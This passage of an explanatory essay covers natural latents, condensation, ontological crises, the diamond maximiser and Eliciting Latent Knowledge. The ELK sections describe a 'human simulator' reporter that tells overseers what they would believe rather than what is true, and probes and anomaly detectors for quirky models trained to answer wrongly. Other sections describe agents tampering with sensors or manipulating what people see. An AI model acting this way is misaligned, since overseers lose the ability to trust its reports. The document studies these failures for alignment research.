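1. Alice's variable is redundant, so she can calculate it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two results always match.
2. Bob's variable mediates. Once its value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
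3. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither of them varies. If each had an even chance of being "hot" or "cold", they would disagree half the time.
4. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

The redundancy condition is also necessary for Alice to have this guarantee. Bob can use any variable that mediates, and X₁ itself mediates, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. If Bob uses X₁, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁, and the same holds for X₂. Her variable must therefore be recoverable from each observation, as the redundancy condition requires.

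A natural latent is therefore the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediating one, since every other mediating variable contains it. Two natural latents for the same pair of observations must determine each other. Because of these properties, Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, though they offer their argument as intuition, not as a theorem. A system with limited capacity has an incentive to pass on the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must cope with missing inputs has an incentive to track whatever several inputs reveal.

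The proof shows only that Bob's variable can be translated into Alice's, not the reverse, since Bob's may contain far more information. It also shows only that the translating function exists, not that anyone could find it or calculate it quickly.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε₁ be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's variable is known. Let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that either observation leaves on its own. If H(A|B) is the uncertainty about Alice's variable A that remains for someone who knows Bob's variable B, then

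H(A|B) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

To see why, split this uncertainty into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

H(A|B) = I(A; X₁ | B) + H(A | B, X₁)

The last term is at most ε₂ by definition. The other term is the information that X₁ gives about A when B is known. This is at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the information X₁ gives about X₂ is ε₁, and X₂ reveals A to within ε₂.

### Two batches of coin tosses

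Suppose Alice and Bob watch two batches of 10,000 tosses. A batch of n tosses fixes the bias p to within a typical error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for n = 10,000 is at most 0.005. If the first batch has 6,012 heads, Bob stores the number 6,012. Alice can work out from it that the bias is about 0.601, give or take 0.005, and the second batch will lead her to nearly the same value. She can therefore translate "bias" into Bob's terms, although Bob has no such concept.

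No finite number of tosses fixes every decimal place of the bias, so a calculation in bits needs a coarser variable. Wentworth and Lorell use the median of a batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, except when the coin is close to fair. For batches of 1,000, they calculate that seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The bias mediates exactly, so ε₁ is zero and the bound is about 0.12 bits. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives:

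| Tosses per batch | Typical error in the bias of a fair coin | Uncertainty about one majority, given the other batch | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.018 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.058 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.67 bits | 1.34 bits |

With batches of five, the guarantee disappears because the majority carries at most one bit of information, which is less than the bound of 1.34 bits. Bob's count doesn't help Alice much either. If he has stored three heads out of five, she can estimate the bias only as about 0.57, give or take 0.17.

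How the data are divided therefore matters as much as their amount. Wentworth and Lorell point out that 1,000 rolls of a die give a poor bound when treated as 1,000 separate observations, because a single roll gives little information about the die's bias. Grouping them into two batches of 500 gives a much better bound. Their earlier draft, from March 2025, used a weaker form of redundancy, in which a variable must still be recoverable after any one observation is removed. A thousand separate rolls easily meet this condition, but the draft needed the extra assumption that Alice's and Bob's variables are related only through what they observe.

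### Where there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists for two observations only if each observation alone determines the latent and the two are independent given it. Many related observations don't meet both conditions. For example, two unreliable sensors might each show 0 or 1 equally often and match 90% of the time. If the latent is the first sensor's reading, the readings are independent given the latent, but the second sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. With no latent, 0.53 bits of shared information remain unexplained. Neither option comes close to satisfying both conditions.

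A staircase light with two switches, one on each floor, fails the conditions for a natural latent in another way. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down, you can't infer anything about the lamp or either switch from just one of the other two, but any two of them determine the third. The three therefore share no information that could be recovered from each one alone, as a natural latent requires, even though people who use the stairs understand how the light works.

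The theorem ensures that two agents have the same information, but even with a perfect natural latent, they can divide that information into different concepts, which is a form of ontology mismatch. For example, every patch of a hot, spinning gear reveals both the gear's temperature and its speed, so the natural latent for the patches is the pair. One agent might store temperature and speed, while another stores their product and their ratio. Each pair determines the other, but neither of the second agent's quantities is temperature, so anyone looking there for a single counterpart to the word "temperature" would not find one.

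### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles this division by sorting information according to the questions it helps to answer. Abram Demski explains the theory in a review also titled *Condensation*. He imagines an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the material on differential equations should have its own notebook, with the tags of both subjects. Otherwise the clerk will fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

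Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole record as short as possible, and the reader usually has to unpack all of it to find anything. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski calls the advantage of condensation "local relevance", meaning that the reader can answer a typical question using only a small part of the record.

Suppose three houses share a power line. For each house, we can ask whether it has power and whether anyone is home. The power is on or off for all three together, each house is independently occupied or empty, and all combinations are equally likely. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch.

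| How the information is stored | One house | Two houses | Three houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A complete notebook for each house | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for the power, one for each house's occupants | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the mathematical version, notebooks become latent variables. For a set of questions Q, the score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Y | latent variables with wider tags)

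where the sum runs over every latent variable Y that is relevant to at least one question in Q. A variable has wider tags than Y if it is relevant to all the same questions and some others. The score can't fall below the joint entropy of the answers, the least possible number of bits. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions, as the third arrangement does. His agreement theorem states that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must have latent variables that approximately correspond.

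This can separate the gear's temperature from its speed. Suppose the questions also cover a bearing that the gear warms and a second gear that it turns. The bearing depends only on the first gear's temperature, and the second gear only on its speed. An agent that stored the product and ratio of temperature and speed would have to fetch both values to answer a question about either part, so it would score worse than one that stored temperature and speed separately.

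The correspondence need not be one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, a series of single steps left or right. Two agents can each summarise the walk by recording the walker's position at different moments. Suppose the first records it at step 500, and the second at steps 490 and 510. The position at step 500 is typically about 22 steps from the start, but the second agent can usually place it to within about two steps. Neither of the second agent's records matches the first agent's, but together they nearly determine it. Eisenstat expects one-to-one agreement only when concepts apply to clearly different sets of observations. A tree and one of its large branches might not meet this condition, since a view of the branch also helps to establish the shape of the tree.

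Condensation and natural latents overlap. In the example of the houses, the power is a natural latent, because every house reveals it and nothing else connects them. But condensation produces a system of variables, some shared by all the questions, some by a few and some specific to one, whereas a natural latent includes only what all the observations share. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents can have in common without a single correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics does not reflect this, since it still picks out one correct set of variables where a perfect condensation exists.

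It doesn't always exist. With the staircase light, each of the three answers takes one bit, and any two take two bits because they share no information. Each piece of information would therefore have to be private to one question, so the three questions together would take three bits, when two are enough. Condensation also doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Demski finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial, too. If visitors asked one question at a time and storage were free, the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each question, with no shared concepts.

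### Objections to the proofs and the evidence

Wentworth published most of the early theory in short, informal posts, and by 2023 critics who tried to reconstruct the proofs had found serious gaps. One theorem held only for infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to windows, which are finite in number. Another showed that a system with a small summary has a convenient mathematical form, but it assumed that the summary existed, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth accepted both points. He defended his informal style by arguing that formal detail does little good until the definitions are right, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

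The 2025 theorem resolves the objection about infinity because it holds for as few as two observations. It also has a full proof and specifies how much each error weakens the result. It doesn't resolve the objection about existence, because it assumes that a natural latent exists. Whether "tree" or "window" is close to being a natural latent remains an empirical question.

Critics also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a division, since things mostly affect their neighbours, and that no sensible agent would use variables that mix distant regions of space. The critics answered that physicists do something similar when they describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Wentworth's reply works well for a gas or a gear, but less well for a legal system or a body of text,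 where physics doesn't determine which parts are neighbours.

The theory may also leave out concepts that seem as natural as any. For example, no single chair in a group of three reveals the number three. Other concepts raise a worry about circularity. To find out what all dogs share, a researcher first has to pick out the dogs. A commenter on an earlier post, also called *Natural latents*, contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. The commenter doubted that anyone can escape the circle completely, because people have to use some of their own concepts to study the world.

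Even temperature is a less simple example than it looks. A gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature, but nothing at the microscopic level is the same in the two. This poses little problem for the mathematics, which defines temperature by what the parts of a system share, not by what they are made of. A bigger problem is that the parts have to be the right size. One molecule carries almost no information about the temperature of the gas, so an agent that tracked molecules individually would find no natural latent there.

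Wentworth and Lorell hope their theorem will also show which scientific concepts survive a change of theory, if the old theory made correct predictions and the new one explains them. The history of physics suggests that a concept may survive only in part. Newton's mass and Einstein's give almost the same numbers for slow-moving objects, but in relativity the mass of a whole need not equal the sum of the masses of its parts, as it does in Newton's theory.

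The direct evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Critics complained in 2023 that it had gone years without a major experiment. Wentworth said he had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that it was still hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. In a 2025 paper, he and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that networks contain features people can interpret, and that different networks often have similar representations. All three observations fit the hypothesis, but none measures mediation or redundancy. Babies also have human brains, and the objection Bosch and colleagues raised about networks trained on human data applies to the evidence from networks. Even a collection of every existing dataset would reflect how people have chosen to measure the world.

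### Whether concepts depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a person who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. A defender of the hypothesis can easily accept these cases, because the systems receive different information, but Harwood's example about goals is harder to accommodate.

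Harwood concludes from a simple game that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which makes it nearly trivial. Two agents play on a 6 by 6 board of black and white squares. Both see the whole board, move a cursor and flip the colour of the square beneath it. The first agent scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. The second scores for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". An agent with plenty of memory could instead list the right move for each of the 36 squares without forming such concepts.

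Wentworth replied in the comments. He agreed that systems need to share an environment, but not that they need similar senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He also rejected the need for similar goals or constraints, and said that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. He does require that the goals call for general-purpose abilities and that the system acquire them. Narrower systems may each use only some of the natural abstractions. A system could also do without them by simulating everything in detail, but this would take vastly more computation or data.

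The mathematics of natural latents supports Harwood's view of his game. The board starts in a random state, so its squares share no information and there is no natural latent for the agents to converge on. "Top half" matters only because of the scoring rule. But another reader pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. Other agents' goals would then be part of the environment. Language models are in a similar position because they learn to predict what people write, so human concepts are useful for them to learn whatever their own goals are.

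Wentworth's condition makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two systems have different concepts, a defender can say that one of them was not general enough. A fair test would need to measure generality independently, before comparing the concepts.

### Applying the theorem to a language model

A person and a language model can take the places of Alice and Bob only if they meet the theorem's assumptions.

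The theorem requires the two agents to share only the observations X₁ and X₂, not everything they observe. Text is the obvious choice, since people and models both read it. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a newspaper article. Either half usually reveals the language and the topic, so these are roughly redundant. But they don't mediate between the halves, which also share names, events and a style. A natural latent would have to cover all of that without including anything that one half merely makes likely in the other, as with the two unreliable sensors. The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the text. Part of a person's concept of warmth, for example, comes from the skin, which a language model doesn't have.

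Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but assume the agents' predictions match exactly. People and networks predict differently. For example, the image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied used patterns people can't see. Small differences in prediction also add up over a long text. If a person's and a model's predictions differ by an average of 0.1 bits per token, the difference over 1,000 tokens is 100 bits. Picking one topic out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so an error bound that had to include all 100 bits would guarantee nothing about the topic.

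People divide text into words and scenes into objects, while models receive text as tokens and images as patches. Larger units avoid this mismatch, because a person and a model can both treat half an article as one observation. But a concept that matters in only one sentence appears in only one half, so it can't be redundant across the two halves.

Even if all three assumptions held, the theorem would reveal little about what happens inside the model. Bob's variable has to mediate between the two halves of the article. In a language model, the activations for the first half do this, because they contain everything the model carries forward to predict the second. Any natural latent of the two halves must therefore be a function of those activations. But by the definition of redundancy, it was already a function of the first half's text, and the activations might only preserve that text in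 another form. To show that the model has the concept in a usable form, researchers would need a narrower bottleneck than the full set of activations, or evidence about how the model encodes what it carries forward.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a theorem about this encoding. It supposes that hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on lie behind a text, and considers a model that has learned to predict the next token. If the possible next tokens are diverse enough and the text so far, x, almost completely determines the concepts, then the model's activation is approximately

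f(x) ≈ A · log P(z|x) + b

where log P(z|x) lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of each concept, A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant vector. Each concept would then contribute to the activation in a simple, additive way. This goes further than the natural latents theorem, which shows only that some function exists. But the condition on x resembles redundancy and can fail in the same way as the batches of five tosses. "She walked to the bank" doesn't settle which kind of bank is meant. The theorem also takes the hidden concepts as given, so it leaves open whether they are the ones people use.

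## Specifying a goal or a question when the model's concepts differ from ours

People state goals in their own concepts, and the connection between those concepts and an AI system's model can break when the system learns something that changes the model. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He assumes that the agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns each state in the agent's model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its model, the function refers to states that the new model doesn't contain. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all.

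A goal defined by sensor readings would still apply after the change, because the agent's sensors stay the same. But the readings are only a proxy for what people want in the world, and an agent that pursues readings may tamper with its sensors to get them.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. After each action, the world moves to a new state, which produces a sensor reading. The table Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action x, and the table A lists the probabilities of the readings in each state.

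To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second function, ψ, maps old states to new ones. With good functions, each model can simulate the other: the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back, and gets what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc's program searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch,

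Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D adds up p log(p/q), where p is a probability in one model and q is the corresponding probability obtained by translation through the other.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program's best result was:

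| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility | Chance of returning to the same cell after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, which takes it to new cell 3. The translation maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, and moving right from there leads to old cell 3. ψ then maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. This step adds −log 0.283, or about 1.26, to the mismatch. Some errors of this kind remain because four cells cannot represent five positions exactly.

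The original goal is preserved, since the agent still heads for the right end. Other goals would translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle cell should count. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is true only towards the ends. From the middle cell, the agent returns to the same cell just 28% of the time.

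De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. His program got stuck in several different solutions, and he reports the best from ten runs. The calculation would also take too long for large models. The method requires both models as explicit tables with the same sensors and actions, which a neural network doesn't provide.

Another weakness is that the method considers only how states behave. Suppose an agent's whole world is a case that holds either a diamond or a perfect fake, and no action can open it. Both states always give the same readings, so a translation that swaps them has no mismatch. The agent could start with a goal about the diamond and end up with one about the fake.

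### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a richer thought experiment in which an agent has unlimited computing power and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent to make diamonds, and it considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. In its models, each carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the utility function counts the 6s with exactly four other 6s on their lists. The agent then runs experiments that reveal nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making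 diamonds. According to Arbital, which calls this step "utility rebinding", there is no known formula for it.

This agent can't take that step, because every world it can imagine consists of indivisible atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the imaginary computer, and it is not obvious what it would then do in the real world. Letting it believe in nuclei would not help if its utility function still counted only indivisible carbon atoms. It would find no diamond in any nuclear world, whatever it did, so it would keep choosing actions for their effects in the unlikely worlds that still had such atoms.

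Programmers today could write the goal in terms of quantum physics, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A practical agent would run into the problem much sooner, even without new physics. It would model an aeroplane as wings when working on aerodynamics and as atoms when working on chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

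Instead of defining "diamond" by hand, the programmers could train the agent on pictures labelled "diamond". But if the agent's goal is to see such pictures, it can satisfy the goal by putting photographs of diamonds in front of its camera. The programmers would have to make the goal refer to what causes the pictures, and a picture has many causes, including the stone, the lamp and the photographer.

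Examples also leave some cases open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and nobody who labelled pictures before neutrons were discovered could have meant to include or exclude it. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes harder to avoid once people describe minds by their parts and abilities. Translating the old goal into the new model requires deciding such cases, and the decision can depend on values.

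The programmers could also search the agent's model for a part that fits a description, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. To find diamond in a nuclear model, they might look for things that contain three kinds of smaller thing, six of each, and are joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. But this works only if they can guess how the model represents matter. A program might predict the camera's readings by simulating a universe in which a civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. "Diamond" would then be an idea in the heads of the simulated inhabitants. Arbital suggests limiting the agent to models in a more readable form, such as networks of causes and effects, but such a network might also simulate an unreadable program.

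An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If it has defined programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, it will have the same problem identifying them as it has identifying diamonds.

A comment below the article objects that the example encourages people to write a model of the world by hand, which nobody expects to work. An agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could relearn it the same way under new physics. The objection is strong for language models, because their designers don't define concepts by hand. But it holds only if the agent learns what people meant rather than something that merely matched it in the examples.

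### Valuing things that may not exist

De Blanc and Arbital begin with a goal that is clear in its original model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are already difficult to connect to the world, because most things people value are latent variables in their own models. For instance, people can only infer another person's happiness, not see it directly, yet they want that person to be happy and not just to look happy.

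Let Z stand for these latent variables and u(Z) for how much a person values a given state of affairs. Since the person can't observe Z, they choose actions by an estimate,

E[u(Z) | what the person has seen, action]

where the average uses the person's own model of the world. An AI system that maximises this estimate can succeed by controlling what the person sees. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news photograph, but most of the pictures don't show any. The system concludes that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

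To maximise u(Z) itself, the system needs to know what Z refers to outside the person's head, and sometimes Z refers to nothing, as when someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because an action may involve things that their model of the world doesn't include. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to judge genetic engineering. The system also can't learn everything people value from their behaviour, because they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

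Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. If the system uses the person's model of the world, it may make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. He wants a test for whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world, and a way to find out what. He thinks this is possible for at least some concepts, such as trees. Even an alien would notice the repeating pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about the others. The theorem on natural latents covers concepts that can be inferred from each of several observations, but it offers little help with a ghost or a smile that may not be sincere.

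### A predictor and a reporter

A system that can't be given a goal in human terms might still be able to answer questions in those terms. People could then use its answers to choose among its plans. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how this could fail. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's doors, sensors and other machinery, often through plans too complicated for people to follow. A network called the predictor takes a plan and the camera's video so far, and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, the video shows a safe diamond because somebody has replaced the stone with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must keep track of the tampering.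 The researchers want to train a second network, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human labellers both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The variables in the two nets need not match. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what lies at each point in space. The reporter should go through those points, find the diamond and choose the human value that fits. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator.

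Another reporter, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them. If z is the predictor's full internal state, v the video and a the plan, the two reporters calculate

direct translator: answer = g(z)

human simulator: answer = h(v, a)

where g translates the predictor's variables into human ones and h imitates human judgement. People can label only cases they understand, and in those cases g and h agree. The answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" might be:

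| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | no | no | yes |
| A robber hides the theft behind a picture that visibly tears | no | no | yes |
| A robber hides the theft perfectly | no | yes | no |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first three cases, so the labels for those cases can't determine which one training produces. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

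### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. They reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible predictor for which it would produce a dishonest reporter, even if that predictor is unlikely. Several of their proposals are attempts to get better labels.

One approach is to have an operator tamper with the vault and label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

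AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but acquiring knowledge by training a network may take much less computation than acquiring it through science. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. People would then fall behind the predictor unless they used much more computation. Christiano and colleagues count that as a failure, because the savings in computation would give developers a reason to use the unexplained system.

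The boldest proposal is for people to adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. The counterexample is ontology mismatch. The best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who reasoned with it would not know how to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the human concepts in such a net "ontology identification". They consider a neat mismatch, in which people reason in terms of solid objects and the AI models atoms, useful as a picture but unlikely. They worry more about messy differences that have no short description.

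Their other proposals add a penalty to the training loss. Since both reporters fit the labels perfectly, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour direct translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translator needs a dictionary, while a simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary is longer than the human model |
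| Computing time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be quick to imitate on the training questions |
| Reliance on late steps in the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before the final video | It may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
| Compatibility with many predictors | A dictionary works for only one predictor | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense for all the others |
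| Inconsistency between similar cases | True answers fit together without extra effort | A reporter can learn to pass the checks that people are able to make |

In the counterexample about late steps, a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is still unclear whether the theft will happen, but people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. The reporter can save time by stopping there and answering "yes".

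Christiano and colleagues think the penalty on computing time is more promising than most. A suitable set of hard questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, because the predictor has already done much of the computation. A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose any story that fits the video.

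The counterexamples show only that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, not that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 45, Alice accepts 68 and Bob accepts 78.

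They then trained probes to predict Alice's answers from the model's activations, and tested them on prompts with Bob's name. A probe trained this way might detect either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. This resembles the ambiguity between the two reporters. Mallen and colleagues made the test harder by training on the easiest quarter of the questions and testing on the hardest quarter.

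They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one that had access to Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, so the share of the gap it recovered was

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

or about three quarters. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the share was 89%. The probes had therefore mostly learned to detect the correct answer, even though the model was about to give a different one.

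Success depended on the layer probed, the subject of the questions and the data used. Probes on middle layers worked best, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. One method needs no labels because it looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the data.

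Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors to flag activations unlike those on Alice's easy questions. The detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. In a comparison on one Mistral model, performance fell or failed to improve on every task except modular addition. One of their detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama 3.1, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks. This weakens the result about detecting unusual activations more than the one about probes, because the probes had to distinguish true statements from false ones under the same name.

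Later experiments hid other kinds of information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, yet they recovered it by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, so the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks for methods that search a model's features for hidden knowledge.

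These experiments test whether researchers can recover an answer that a model does not give, but they hardly test ontology mismatch. Cities, sums and secret words are human concepts that the models had learned from human text. A quirky model also had to give Alice correct answers, so its training favored keeping them. By contrast, the vault's predictor might have no single direction for "the diamond is in the room", and nobody would know the correct answers in the cases that matter.

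### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

How much of this difficulty arises depends partly on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, has written that an AI does not think in the concepts people use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth instead expects most human concepts to have a reasonably short and reliable translation into a powerful AI's model of the world. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being right, and says that if it is, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable. In that case, instructions, goals and attempts to read the system's thoughts would all depend on translations that fail when the system does something new.

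In the comments, Wentworth defends the opposite view for the sake of argument. He imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, because it contains the fields they are made of, but it doesn't think in terms of "person" or any other human concept. It could still pass a physics exam by simulating the examiner to find which marks on the paper would earn full points, which would make it what ARC calls a human simulator.

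A reader replied that such a system could learn what people mean by "company" or "accept" by predicting how they would answer questions about those words, and that lacking the concepts would hardly matter if it acted just as though it had them. Another reader answered that this works only while there is somebody to predict. During training, "what the philosopher approves of" might coincide with a pattern of sound waves in the philosopher's room. Once the philosopher leaves, a system that had learned to track the sound waves would pursue something unrelated to approval. A counterargument in support of the first reader is that training on large amounts of English strongly rewards a good translation between a model's internal concepts and English, and that training should favor simple translations.

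No computer could simulate the world at the level of quantum fields, so the example shows only that competence does not logically require human concepts. One commenter pointed out that an AI that could not understand people's values could not understand their physics books either, and would have to spend time rebuilding science from experiments. A less extreme possibility is that an AI understands human concepts perfectly well but finds that they describe the world badly. An adult can likewise understand a four-year-old who divides everyone into good people and evil people, but could not govern a country by those categories. Such an AI would face the dilemma described in *The Pointers Problem*.

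Yudkowsky's reply is more moderate than the view Wentworth attributed to him. It wouldn't surprise him if an AI had thoughts about electrons, because electrons belong to the outside world. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who has to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective too. He also suspects that more of their disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any intended goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

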